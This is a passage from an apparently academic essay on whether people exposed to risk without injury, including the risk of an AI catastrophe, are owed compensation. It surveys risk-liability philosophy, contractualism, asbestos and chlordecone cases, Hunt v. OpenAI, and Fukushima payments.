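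If risk were a harm, it would also be easy to count the same harm twice. If a 1% risk of a $1 million injury is itself a $10,000 harm, then Tice, who exposed Summers to that risk and then hit him, would owe $1,010,000. Someone who suffered the same wound after a 50% risk would be owed $1.5 million. Finkelstein answers that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so each victim suffered $1 million of harm in total. But then being hit made the first victim $990,000 worse off and the second only $500,000 worse off, though their wounds are identical.

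Double payment is easy to avoid, since anyone who pays for a risk in advance can deduct that payment from what they owe if an injury follows. But the problem is still a fairly strong reason to doubt that risk is a harm in the way a wound is.

### Wronged without being harmed

Simonson still did something wrong. In Rowe's example, a drunk driver narrowly misses a pedestrian. She plausibly wrongs him even if he never notices her, although she does him no harm. Adriana Placani argues that such a wrong is also a harm, because gambling with someone's life sets back their interest in being treated with dignity. Rowe replies that the insult is just as great when the gun holds a blank, so it comes from how Beth acts rather than from any real chance of injury.

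So Simonson probably didn't make Summers's life go worse, but he did treat Summers in a way he had no right to. Many people think that a wrong calls for compensation only when it also does harm. *Unrealized Torts* (2002) defends this position for the law of negligence, arguing that people have a duty to take care not to injure others, but no separate duty to avoid creating risks. On this view, Summers would have a claim against Tice but not against Simonson.

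Nicole Vincent, in *Compensation for Mere Exposure to Risk* (2005), also resists payment without injury. Vincent argues against the legal scholar Glen Robinson, who wanted people exposed to toxic substances to be able to sue immediately for the value of the risk. Robinson pointed out that courts already award damages to patients whose doctors have destroyed their chance of recovery. If people can collect for losing a chance of something good, he argued, they should be able to collect for gaining a chance of something bad.

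Vincent replies by imagining a room with four doors. Three have lions behind them and the fourth leads to safety, but you don't know which is which. The safe door and two of the lion doors are unlocked. If I lock the safe door, you are certain to meet a lion when you try to leave. If I instead unlock the third lion door, your odds get worse but you may still get out. Vincent argues that you suffer an actual loss in the first case, because you lose your only chance of escape, but not in the second, where you only gain a risk.

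But the example compares a certainty with a risk, which isn't the same as comparing a loss with a gain. Suppose the room had two safe doors and I locked one. You would have lost a chance of safety without being doomed, which looks exactly like gaining a risk. Handfield and Pisciotta make a similar point about a lottery ticket. If somebody burns your ticket, "you lost a chance at the jackpot" and "he exposed you to a risk of missing the jackpot" describe the same event.

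Vincent has a better point about causes. In the real hunting case, the court knew that someone had injured Summers and only had to decide who should pay. With exposure alone, nobody knows whether there will be any injury to explain. But Vincent asks whether Robinson's proposal fits existing tort law, and doesn't argue separately that a fair system must require a loss.

Robinson would award damages only while the risk is still unresolved, which affects how much we can learn about AI from the hunting case. Simonson's bullet was in the air for a second or two, and by the time Summers could have asked for payment, everybody knew that it had missed. We may feel that Simonson owes nothing partly because we know the outcome. Theusch, by contrast, could ask for payment during years in which nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe will happen.

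If Summers has a claim based on the wrong alone, the money could serve several purposes. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023; a different Perry) challenge the rule that negligence requires actual damage and list four kinds of award that could apply without it. Nominal damages, perhaps a dollar, would put on record that Simonson wronged Summers. Punitive damages would punish Simonson. Disgorgement would take away whatever he gained by being careless, such as the fee he saved by skipping a safety course. Risk-based damages would match the size of the risk, here $10,000.

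A developer would owe very different amounts under these remedies. A token dollar for everyone alive would total about $8 billion. Disgorgement would depend on how much the developer saved by skimping on safety, so one that spent heavily on safety and still endangered everybody might owe nothing. Only the risk-based award matches Theusch's claim for exposure itself.

Rosenberg (1996) argues in *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases* that deterrence is the strongest justification for such awards. If careless hunters paid $10,000 a shot, a hundred shots would cost them $1 million, the same as the one injury those shots can be expected to cause. They would have a reason to take care before anybody got hurt. But a fine paid to the state would deter them just as well, so deterrence explains why Simonson should pay without explaining why the money should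 go to Summers.

### McCarthy's $10,000 debt

The philosopher David McCarthy does give a reason why the money should go to Summers. Standard theories hold one person liable to another only if he caused them harm, and usually only if he was at fault. In *Liability and risk*, McCarthy (1996) criticizes each of these conditions and bases liability on the risk that one person imposes on another. This is the risk-liability view, which McCarthy (1997) connects to a theory of rights in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*.

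McCarthy starts with a case that doesn't involve risk. You are away on vacation, and I suddenly need a little of a drug that you own in order to save my life. I may take it, but afterwards I owe you for it, because I infringed your right even though I did nothing wrong. Likewise, a good reason for building advanced AI would not by itself cancel what its developers owe.

McCarthy claims that people have a right that others not impose risks on them. This right doesn't forbid driving, because a right can give way when infringing it does enough good. The greater the burden, the more good is required, and McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. A drive to work burdens each bystander so little that the ordinary benefits of driving are enough.

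The last step is that someone who infringes a right generally owes compensation, and compensation for a risk has to make up for the burden. Simonson imposes a 1% chance of a $1 million loss on Summers, so he owes Summers $10,000 from the moment he fires, whether or not he hits.

Most people would find it strange if Summers sent that bill. McCarthy's explanation is that Simonson can pay in either of two ways. He can give Summers $10,000, under what McCarthy calls the Direct Payment Rule, or he can guarantee to compensate Summers fully if the shot hits, under the Natural Lottery Rule. A 1% chance of receiving $1 million is also worth $10,000, so on this account the guarantee covers what Simonson owes Summers even if the shot misses and no money changes hands.

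The guarantee is usually much more convenient, because it avoids the bookkeeping that troubled Nozick. If a risk is one in ten thousand, people would have to pay for the risk ten thousand times as often as they would have to compensate an injury. Keating's *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* quotes a 1970 American government study in which a "good" driver in Washington made an average of at least nine errors in five minutes. Paying for each error would mean more than a hundred small payments an hour. A guarantee also removes the need to know the probability. If Simonson will compensate any injury he causes, Summers is covered whether the risk was 1% or 10%.

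This assumes that the guarantee can be honored. Suppose Simonson owns only $100,000. His promise to pay $1 million is then worth 1% of $100,000, or $1,000, so he still owes $9,000 even though he missed. A guarantee against extinction is worth nothing, so the whole debt is still owed. Nozick suggested paying everyone exposed to a risk of death only as a substitute for compensating those who die, which is impossible. On McCarthy's theory, though, paying everyone exposed is the only way left for developers to pay what they already owe.

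But direct payment brings back the need to know the probability, and experts' estimates differ by at least a factor of ten.

McCarthy also answers the charge of double counting. If Summers had one right against being endangered and another against being hit, Tice would owe him for both. McCarthy denies that there is a second right. He argues that deliberately wounding someone is just imposing a risk with a probability of one, so the right against risk already covers it, and Tice owes $1 million in total. This implies that Tice and Simonson infringed the same right to the same degree, which many people will find hard to believe because only one of them shot Summers.

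McCarthy doesn't exempt small risks either. Suppose Smith has a poisonous chemical and doesn't want to pay for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbor bears a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each bear a 1 in a million risk. Using the river causes one expected death, and using the pond causes only 0.00001. Yet if rights protected people only against high risks, Smith might infringe a right by using the pond but not by using the river. The lowest of the earlier estimates for AI, 2 in 100,000 a year, looks negligible for Theusch, but across eight billion people it comes to 160,000 expected deaths a year.

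### Who counts as imposing a risk

Handfield and Pisciotta defend the risk-liability view and add to McCarthy's list of ways to pay. Under a proportional rule, which McCarthy also suggested, everyone who endangered the victim shares the cost of an actual injury in proportion to the risk they created. Under Handfield and Pisciotta's hybrid rule, each person owes an amount equal to the expected harm of their action, as with direct payment, but the money goes to whoever gets hurt. The rules work out as follows in the hunting case.

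| Rule | Tice pays | Simonson pays | Summers receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Guarantee (natural lottery) | $1 million | nothing | $1 million |
| Proportional | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Hybrid | $10,000 to a pool | $10,000 to a pool | $1 million from the pool |

The hybrid rule needs about a hundred such shots to fill the pool for each injury. It would suit hunting or driving fairly well, because careless people would pay the same whatever their luck and injured people would still get full compensation. Like the guarantee and the proportional rule, it would be useless in an extinction.

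A harder problem is deciding who imposed a risk on whom. Handfield and Pisciotta imagine a hang-glider who plans to land in a field. His landing poses little danger to others unless someone is walking there, so it takes both of them to create the serious danger. One could say that the glider endangers the walker or that the walker endangers himself. They suggest borrowing the answer from negligence law. If everyone were careful, nobody would count as having imposed a risk, and if only some people were careless, they would count as having imposed the extra risk.

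This would help a developer a great deal. If Simonson had fired on a proper range with every precaution, he would owe nothing for the remaining danger, and a careful developer could argue that it owes nothing either. McCarthy's drug example supports the opposite conclusion, because there I owe you for the drug although I did nothing wrong. Whether careful developers owe Theusch anything depends on which view is right, and McCarthy's seems better suited to a danger that would be enormous even if everyone took care. Handfield and Pisciotta, however, deny that normal behavior is automatically careful. They mention an argument that driving an SUV without a good reason puts other people at unacceptable risk, even though it is common. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that its competitors take the same risks.

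Another version of Perry's puzzle about probability arises here. If physics had already settled that Simonson would miss, it is unclear what the $10,000 is for. Handfield and Pisciotta reply that the view requires risk to be only a wrong, not a harm, and that people judge wrongs by the evidence available at the time. The relevant probability is the one a reasonable person in Simonson's place would have assigned, which is still 1% after the bullet has missed. If advanced AI turned out to have been safe all along, developers would still owe compensation for the risk that the evidence supported when they built it.

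Arthur Ripstein, a legal philosopher, objects that a theory based on risk can't explain why the victim's actual loss sets the damages. The guarantee avoids this objection, because promising to cover the actual loss is one way of paying for the risk. But Handfield and Pisciotta concede that Ripstein's account probably fits current law better. Even in the real hunting case, the court only shifted the burden of proof onto the two careless men and didn't make anyone pay for a risk that had injured nobody. Handfield and Pisciotta recommend the risk-liability view as a standard for reforming the law, and it rests mainly on the judgment that someone like Jones, the hospital visitor exposed to radiation, should get money now.

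### What people could reasonably reject

People who distrust talk of rights can approach the question through contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. On this theory, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that someone could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints never add up to a large one. It is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Killing one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort is therefore wrong, because his complaint is far stronger than any one of theirs.

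A principle that let people fire carelessly toward others would be easy to reject, since a 1% risk of a serious wound outweighs the trouble of looking first. The harder cases for the theory are risky activities that are worth having. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses air travel and Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people live as he does, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by a piece falling off an airplane, so about ten of them will be hit. Jeb is one of them, and he loses an arm.

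Contractualists disagree about when Jeb gets to object. On the ex ante view, he objects before anyone flies. His complaint is then about a one-in-a-million chance of injury, which is much weaker than a traveler's complaint about never flying, so air travel is allowed. On the ex post view, complaints depend on how things can be expected to turn out. Somebody will lose an arm, and that person's complaint counts in full even though nobody yet knows who it will be. Air travel is therefore forbidden unless the airlines compensate the injured well enough to answer the complaint.

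Endörfer then compares two ways airlines could pay. They could give $500,000, which by assumption makes up for the injury, to each person they hit, or they could give 50 cents to each of the ten million people and nothing more to anyone. Both should cost about $5 million. Before anyone is hit, the two are worth exactly the same to Jeb, so under ex ante contractualism he has no ground for rejecting the 50 cents. If the airlines offered a dollar instead, he would have to prefer it to the promise of $500,000 if he is hit. Endörfer finds it callous to tell a man who has just lost his arm that the dollar he already received was his compensation.

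Defenders of the ex ante form could reply that everyone has a duty to help an injured man. But if that duty is generous enough to replace $500,000, the ex post form could rely on it too, and would no longer be too strict about air travel, which was the main reason for avoiding it. If the duty covers only a ride to the hospital, Jeb is still badly off. Defenders could also say that people fear ending up uncompensated, or dislike gambling with large losses. Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger advance payment would make up for either. The same reply applies to paying both 50 cents beforehand and $500,000 afterwards, because on the ex ante view a flat dollar in advance would be just as good.

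This is a convincing objection to paying only in advance when the payer could easily compensate the injured later. It would be somewhat weaker if every resident could buy full insurance for 50 cents, though it would still apply to a farmer who hadn't bought any.

Neither form, as Endörfer describes them, gives Summers much of a complaint about Simonson once the bullet has missed. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) proposes a version that does, by keeping the ex post point of view but letting people object to the risks they have lived under as well as the injuries they have suffered. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith, Smith can complain that Jones put him in such danger even if the gun doesn't fire. If it does fire, he can also complain of being shot. Suikkanen uses these complaints to decide which principles people can reject, but doesn't turn them into sums of money.

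### When everyone would be injured together

Jeb was one of ten unlucky people among ten million. An AI extinction would kill everyone, which changes what both forms of contractualism imply.

Suikkanen borrows an example about a village after a war. A hundred laborers are about to till a field with one buried mine, which is certain to injure one of them. You can remove the mine, but doing so will give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. In the ex ante form, each laborer has a 1% chance of the injury, which makes each complaint only a tenth as strong as yours, so you may leave the mine. In the ex post form, one laborer's full injury outweighs your pneumonia, so you have to remove it.

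If the mine is instead a large bomb with a 1% chance of going off and injuring all hundred laborers at once, each laborer's risk is still 1% and the expected number of injuries is still one. The ex ante verdict stays the same, but the ex post verdict is no longer clear, because there is a 99% chance that nobody will get hurt.

Endörfer gives two tests for when an injury is foreseeable enough to count in full: each of *n* people faces about a 1 in *n* chance of injury, or at least one injury is nearly certain. Endörfer treats the tests as equivalent, and they give the same answer for falling airplane parts. But the bomb passes the first test, because each of the hundred laborers faces a 1 in 100 chance of injury, and fails the second, because the chance that anyone gets hurt is only 1%.

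The LEAP panel's forecast of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress raises the same problem. It implies at least 40 million expected deaths, but also a 95% chance that this catastrophe kills no one. By the first test, somebody's death counts in full. No payment can compensate for it, so the ex post form would forbid the work unless a ban could be expected to lead to more deaths. Endörfer defends letting ambulances run red lights on the same grounds. By the second test, death isn't foreseeable, and ex post contractualists may discount it to reflect the 5% chance, much as ex ante contractualists do. It would be odd if a theory gave a danger less weight because the danger threatened everyone at once. But Endörfer was writing about routine activities that injure a few people, and the tests weren't designed for this case.

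The ex ante form gives a clearer answer about payment. Endörfer notes that people at risk can reject a principle that offers them no compensation if another principle offers some at similar social cost, because the compensation improves their prospects and the activity can still go ahead. Theusch could use that argument to demand an advance payment from developers, provided the payment wouldn't ruin them. The charge of callousness wouldn't apply if everyone would die, because no survivor would be left with a missing arm and a dollar in compensation.

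That changes if the catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, the threshold in the LEAP forecast, and leaves billions of people alive, many of them injured or bereaved. A survivor who had received $220 before losing his sight would be in Jeb's position, and he would still need a claim against any developer that still existed.

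## Asbestos workers in court: exposure without illness

American courts have dealt with danger without injury mostly in cases about asbestos, a mineral once common in insulation. Its dust can cause cancer decades after someone breathes it, so many people spend years at risk without being ill. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for the Metro-North commuter railroad, worked around asbestos for about an hour of each working day from 1985 to 1988, and was often covered in dust as he stripped old insulation from pipes. He began to fear cancer after attending an asbestos awareness class in 1987. Regular check-ups found nothing wrong with him, but one of his experts put his added risk of dying from an asbestos disease at 1% to 5%, and the other at 1% to 3%. These estimates are close to the 0.5% to 5% risk that each person faces from AI by 2050 under the LEAP panel's forecast for rapid progress.

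Buckley sued under a federal law that makes railroads compensate workers for injuries caused by the railroads' negligence. Metro-North conceded negligence, so the dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997) was over whether he had suffered anything that counted as an injury. Buckley made two of the four claims that Theusch might make. He sought compensation for his fear and for a precaution, the check-ups he would need in future, but not for the risk itself. He lost both claims.

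American courts compensate only certain groups of people for fear caused by carelessness. One group is those in the "zone of danger", meaning that the careless act either struck them or put them at immediate risk of physical harm. Buckley argued that the dust had struck him. The court disagreed, because the dust might make him ill only many years later. The earlier cases involved things that could injure a person on the spot, such as a car crash, a gas explosion or a train that narrowly missed someone. Under this rule, Summers might collect for his fright at Simonson's bullet only if he heard it go past.

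Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the opinion, had practical reasons for keeping these groups small. Judges and juries can't easily tell real fear from exaggeration. In Buckley's case, there was evidence that workers had complained to supervisors, but he had kept working with insulation when he could have transferred, and kept smoking against his doctors' advice. Contact with carcinogens is also very common. Breyer cited an estimate that 21 million Americans had worked around asbestos, and worried about "unlimited and unpredictable liability". Money paid to healthy people for their fear might also leave less for those who later fell ill.

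Breyer raised these worries as questions and admitted that the court didn't have the answers. The last worry was serious for asbestos because Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, had gone bankrupt in 1982, and by 1995 the trust that took over its asbestos debts was paying victims ten cents on the dollar.

A worker who is already ill is in a much better position. In *Norfolk & Western v. Ayers*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2003) let railroad workers with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, collect for their fear of cancer as well. An expert testified that about 10% of people with asbestosis had died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The difference in risk partly justifies treating these workers differently from Buckley. But Buckley's risk wasn't zero, and under the rule he can collect nothing for his fear, however well he proves that fear.

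### Who pays for the check-ups

A claim for *medical monitoring* covers tests that a person needs only because of an exposure. Buckley wanted $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200. The Supreme Court compared this with settlements that a group representing asbestos manufacturers reached between 1988 and 1993, which averaged about $12,500 for people injured by asbestos. If all 21 million exposed workers had received what Buckley asked for, the total would have been about $718 billion, roughly a twelfth of the country's yearly output at the time.

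It was also unclear which tests were needed only because of the asbestos exposure. Buckley's own expert conceded that the American Cancer Society recommended periodic colon screening regardless of exposure, and wouldn't rule out that smokers like Buckley would benefit from chest X-rays even without it. Insurance or an employer might already pay for some of the tests, in which case a lump sum would pay for them twice.

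These reasons count more against a lump sum than against paying at all. New Jersey's highest court had already recommended a court-supervised fund that would pay for tests as people had them, so that nobody could pocket the money and skip the tests. Breyer left open whether the railroad law might permit a narrower rule of this kind. Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and John Paul Stevens dissented on the question of paying for check-ups.

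States still disagree about whether people who aren't ill can claim the cost of medical monitoring. Since *Buckley*, the highest courts of West Virginia (1999), Missouri (2007), Massachusetts (2009) and Maryland (2013) have allowed some form of the claim, and Vermont's legislature created one in 2022. The highest courts of Michigan (2005), New York (2013) and New Hampshire (2023) have refused. Oregon's also refused in 2008, in the case of a smoker who had an increased risk of lung cancer but no cancer. Even in the states that allow the claim, the defendant pays only for the medical tests, without compensating people for the risk itself.

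### The French harm of anxiety

French courts also require harm before awarding compensation, but they count the anxiety of living with a serious risk as a harm (*préjudice d'anxiété*). The labor chamber of France's highest court for private disputes first accepted this in May 2010, for workers from sites on an official asbestos list. These workers did not have to prove their exposure, their employer's fault, or their anxiety. Workers from unlisted sites could not claim for anxiety, however much asbestos they had breathed.

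The full court ended that restriction on April 5, 2019, in a case against the electricity company EDF, ruling that any employee could sue if asbestos exposure had created a high risk of serious illness (Cour de cassation, 2019). But it also overturned the €10,000 that a lower court had awarded to a former power station worker. The lower court had refused to consider EDF's evidence of its safety measures, even though an employer that has taken all the measures the law requires isn't liable. It had also described the permanent worry that asbestos causes without establishing that this man suffered from it.

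Five months later the Cour de cassation (2019) extended the rule to any harmful or toxic substance. A French employee must now prove exposure to such a substance, a high risk of serious illness, and anxiety that he personally suffers as a result.

Workers sue in groups, so sums that are small for each worker can be large for an employer, according to *Prejudice of anxiety, asbestos, industrial tribunal, allowance for early cessation of activity*. EDF had 109 appeals before the court, which at €10,000 each would have cost it about €1.1 million.

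A case about the insecticide chlordecone extended the idea beyond the workplace. Banana growers in Guadeloupe and Martinique, two French islands in the Caribbean, used the chemical from 1972 to 1993. It stays in soil and water for decades and raises the risk of prostate cancer. Nearly 1,300 people sued the French State for €15,000 each, or about €19 million in total.

On March 11, 2025, the Cour administrative d'appel de Paris (2025) held the State at fault, but decided that living in Guadeloupe or Martinique was not enough for a claim. A study had found detectable chlordecone in the blood of 90% of the islanders, but only 14% of adults in Guadeloupe and 25% in Martinique had more than 0.4 micrograms per liter, the level below which experts consider the long-term risk negligible. Each claimant therefore needed personal evidence of heavy exposure, such as a blood or soil test. Men also had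 to show a high risk of prostate cancer, and women had to be pregnant or planning a pregnancy, because the established risks for women concerned premature birth and harm to the child. One man succeeded by showing that his blood level was 0.47 micrograms per liter and that his father had died of prostate cancer.

Claimants who showed a high enough risk of a serious enough illness didn't have to prove any psychological symptoms. This comes close to paying for exposure itself, although claimants still had to know about their risk. The court refused to pay people for fear of an illness they had already developed, and told them to claim for the illness instead. This avoids the double payment that troubled philosophers who treat risk as a harm.

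Only 11 people benefited, less than 1% of those who sued, according to the government's reply to a question in the Assemblée nationale. The State still appealed, saying it wanted France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to settle the conditions for compensation.

In June 2026 the French parliament passed a law acknowledging the State's share of responsibility for the harm. According to Kombila (2026), in *Chlordécone*, the law sets up no working compensation scheme and doesn't say how anyone should prove exposure. The law gives the government a year to report on whether to extend an existing pesticide fund, now limited to people who fell ill through their work, to everyone whom chlordecone has made ill. Even that extension wouldn't cover people who are exposed but healthy. The State continued its appeal after the law passed, and the deputy William, in *Sur le désistement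 de l'État suite à l'entrée en vigueur*, complained that it was contesting responsibility it had already recognized. In November 2026, JSS's *Le chlordécone, un scandale sanitaire aux maigres réponses judiciaires* (2026) still described the affair as a legal dead end.

### Negligence without harm

The Supreme Court of Canada has rejected claims for risk alone more directly. In *Atlantic Lottery v. Babstock* (2020), the plaintiffs argued that video gambling machines in Newfoundland and Labrador were deceptive and inherently dangerous. They sought the lottery company's profits without proving that the machines had harmed any particular player. The court threw the case out, holding that people have a right not to suffer damage from an unreasonable risk, but no right to be free from the prospect of damage.

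The judges also asked why any one person exposed to a risk should get everything the defendant gained from it. This is a good objection to giving an AI developer's profits to whoever sues first, since eight billion people could claim them, but a weaker objection to damages that match each person's own risk.

Adar and Perry want courts to drop the harm requirement, so that people could sue as soon as somebody exposed them to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk. They prefer this to stretching the meaning of harm to cover risk, or looking for another harm that the risk has caused, such as anxiety. French judges awarded damages for anxiety, and Buckley sought them without success.

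The least convincing of their three arguments is that negligence law is incoherent. It requires people to take reasonable care toward others, which suggests that carelessness is already a breach of duty, yet nobody can sue until the breach does damage. But the law can consistently require everyone to be careful and let only those who get hurt sue, just as a school can forbid running in the corridors and call parents only when a child breaks an arm.

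Their argument from fairness is that a careless person wrongs those he endangers, whether or not they are later harmed. Metro-North admitted its negligence but owed Buckley nothing, and he could only hope to stay healthy. As with Simonson's shot, the argument shows that Buckley had a complaint, but it doesn't settle whether the remedy should be money.

The argument from efficiency is stronger. If negligence law is supposed to discourage careless behavior, it makes little sense to wait until someone is harmed. Adar and Perry would let people seek an *injunction*, a court order to stop, while they were still being exposed. Buckley could then have asked a judge in 1985 to make Metro-North protect him from the dust. But the injunction would not have compensated him for the risk he had already faced.

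The obvious reply is Breyer's worry about a flood of claims. Anyone nearly hit by a speeding car could sue the driver, leaving courts less time for people who were injured. Adar and Perry would limit claims to unreasonable risks, but those are common. An ordinary near miss on the road might be worth a few dollars in risk-based damages and cost thousands to litigate.

This worry is less persuasive for AI than for asbestos or traffic. Each near miss on the road has its own facts, but an extinction risk from one developer is nearly the same for everybody, so a single case could decide everyone's claim. Judges also wouldn't have to test anyone's sincerity, because a claim for exposure doesn't depend on fear. The total liability might be enormous, but under risk-based damages that would happen only if the expected harm were enormous too.

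Breyer's concern for people who fall ill later still applies to any disaster short of extinction. A developer that paid out most of its wealth for exposure would have little left for the survivors, or for people injured by its products in ordinary ways. Breyer's complaint that the statistics are usually "controversial and uncertain" is more serious for AI than it was for asbestos. Buckley's two experts disagreed about whether the upper limit of his risk was 3% or 5%, while estimates for AI range from a fraction of a percent to well over 10%.

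### Suing an AI developer

Suppose that Theusch, or somebody like him in France or Canada, sued over the risk of an AI catastrophe and nothing else.

| Rule | Who could sue | What they would have to prove | Where the suit would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Buckley* (fear) | People struck or in immediate physical danger | Negligence and real distress | No impact and no immediate danger |
| Medical monitoring | People exposed to toxic substances, in some states | A need for extra tests | No medical test can detect the danger |
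| French labor rule | Employees | A harmful substance, a high risk of serious illness, personal anxiety | AI is not a toxic substance, and few people work for a developer |
| Chlordecone ruling | Residents, against the State | State fault, heavy personal exposure, an established high risk | No personal evidence, and experts dispute the risk |
| *Babstock* | People who have suffered damage | The damage and its cause | No damage |
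| Adar and Perry's proposal | Anyone put at unreasonable risk | That the risk was foreseeable and unreasonable, and how large it was | Perhaps nowhere, but the size of the risk would be hard to prove |

Some American courts would require an even higher risk before compensating fear. In 1993 California's highest court held that someone who sues over negligence and isn't ill can usually collect for fear of cancer only if they are more likely than not to develop it. A similar rule for AI would require a risk above 50%, and even Hubinger's figure of over 10% is well below that.

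A rough equivalent of medical monitoring for AI would be to inspect the systems that might cause a catastrophe, rather than the people exposed to the risk. A court could make developers pay for independent tests of their models through a supervised fund like New Jersey's. Theusch would receive no money, but he might get earlier warning.

The French ruling on chlordecone is the most interesting to adapt. The judges required blood tests because some islanders had absorbed far more of the poison than others. No such test is possible for AI, but it is less necessary because an extinction would kill everyone. A court could therefore reasonably drop the requirement, but it would then have to allow claims from the whole population. The Paris judges avoided that result by ruling that living on the islands wasn't enough. They also accepted only illnesses that existing research had linked to chlordecone,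 and no comparable research establishes the probability of an AI catastrophe.

At least one person has filed a suit of this kind. In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who campaigns for AI safety, sued OpenAI in federal court, representing himself. His *Scientific American* article, "Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT," cites warnings of extinction as well as nearer dangers such as job losses and misinformation. Instead of compensation, he wanted OpenAI to stop offering its products in Hawaii until it adopted safety measures it had endorsed, including a promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research.

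OpenAI won the first ruling in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), which the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii issued on September 17, 2025. To sue in an American federal court, a person needs *standing*, which means an injury that is concrete, personal and either actual or imminent, that the defendant caused, and that the court can remedy. The judge found that Hunt failed nearly all of these requirements. His complaint described what AI "could" or "may" do, but a threatened injury has to be "certainly impending". He faced the same dangers as every other resident of Hawaii, and his expertise in AI safety didn't give him a personal stake. An order against OpenAI would also do little good while its competitors carried on. The judge quoted a 2024 decision from California, which had dismissed another complaint about AI's risks to humanity and reminded the plaintiffs that they were "in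 a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

The judge let Hunt amend most of his claims. The legal news service Mealey's reported on what is evidently the same case. The plaintiff filed an amended complaint and asked for a restraining order, and on October 9 a federal judge in Hawaii ordered OpenAI to respond to that request (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). A week later OpenAI again argued that possible future harms are not injuries (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025).

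A claim for money would avoid one of Hunt's problems, because a check from OpenAI would compensate him whatever its competitors did. But it would run into *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists or criminals. Those whose reports it had sent to businesses could sue, but another 6,332 people could not, because the company hadn't sent their reports to anyone and a risk of future harm is not enough by itself for damages in federal court. The court compared them to a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. Unlike hers, the risk to Theusch hasn't passed, but the rule would still bar his claim.

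State governments can sue more easily. In June 2026 the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI over the dangers of ChatGPT, calling it a public nuisance and accusing Altman of "utter disregard for the risk to human life". A state can bring a nuisance claim on behalf of its whole public, so it doesn't matter that everyone faces the same danger. But such a claim mainly serves to make a company stop what it is doing, and Theusch wouldn't necessarily receive any money from it.

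Theusch's best chance would be a new law in his own state. State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing, and Minnesota's legislature could create a claim for exposure, as Vermont's did for medical check-ups. The legislature would have to decide how large a risk must be to qualify and how much money each unit of risk is worth, which judges have so far declined to do.

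## Fukushima and the American test sites: paying populations exposed to radiation

In Hansson's leukemia example, no test can show which patients the chemical made ill. A government could make the polluter pay everyone exposed, or it could compensate every patient, whatever the cause of the illness. Japan paid whole towns after the 2011 reactor accident at Fukushima. The United States pays people who lived downwind of its nuclear tests, but only if they have since developed certain cancers.

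### Japan's flat payments

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The government ordered everyone within 20 kilometers to leave, and later extended the order to some people farther away. Outside the evacuation zones, some families fled on their own, but most people stayed.

A government panel, the Dispute Reconciliation Committee for Nuclear Damage Compensation, decided what TEPCO should pay the people outside the zones. Its *Supplement to Interim Guidelines* (2011), issued that December, listed 23 municipalities in Fukushima Prefecture, including the cities of Fukushima, Koriyama and Iwaki. Children and pregnant women who had been living there on the day of the accident would get ¥400,000 each, about $5,000 at the time. Other residents would get ¥80,000 each, about $1,000.

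The committee thought that anyone might reasonably have been afraid in the first weeks, when reactor buildings were exploding and information was scarce. Once radiation readings were available, it considered fear reasonable mainly for children and pregnant women, who may be more sensitive to radiation. Their payment therefore ran to the end of December, while the payment to other adults covered only the first weeks. The committee chose the municipalities based on their distance from the plant and the evacuation zones, the published readings, and how many residents had left.

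People who stayed received the same amount as people who left. Leaving eased people's fear but cost them money, and some residents had no way to leave. The committee also thought that checking when each person had left, and for how long, would be nearly impossible and would delay payment.

The money was officially for fear, disruption and extra living costs, but residents didn't have to prove any of these. Someone who never worried and spent nothing extra got the same ¥80,000 as a frightened neighbor. French courts, by contrast, make people prove their own exposure before compensating them for anxiety. Because the Japanese committee asked what an ordinary person could reasonably have feared, its scheme came close to paying for exposure itself, judged by the evidence available at the time.

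### The 2022 revision

In March 2022, judgments in seven group lawsuits against TEPCO became final, and some of the awards differed from the guidelines. The committee responded that December with the *Fifth Supplement to the Interim Guidelines* (2022). It kept the payment for children and pregnant women at ¥400,000 and raised the payment for other adults to ¥200,000, because they too had reason to fear another accident until the government declared the plant under control on December 16, 2011.

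TEPCO could deduct what it had already paid, usually ¥80,000 under the first guidelines and ¥40,000 for extra expenses. Its table of additional payments therefore shows a typical adult in the 23 municipalities getting only another ¥80,000.

The committee added a payment for anxiety about health, for people from places outside the 20-kilometer zone but where the dose might reach 20 millisieverts in a year. Most people get two or three millisieverts a year from natural background radiation. Adults would get ¥300,000, and children and pregnant women ¥600,000, on top of their other compensation.

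This payment also covered only the months to the end of 2011. In December of that year, the prefecture estimated from a survey that residents' external doses were below 100 millisieverts, the level at which studies had found more cancer, and judged health effects unlikely. The committee thought this news had eased people's anxiety, but still awarded money for the months before they heard it. Handfield and Pisciotta likewise judge Simonson's missed shot by the evidence available when he fired.

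### What residents complained about

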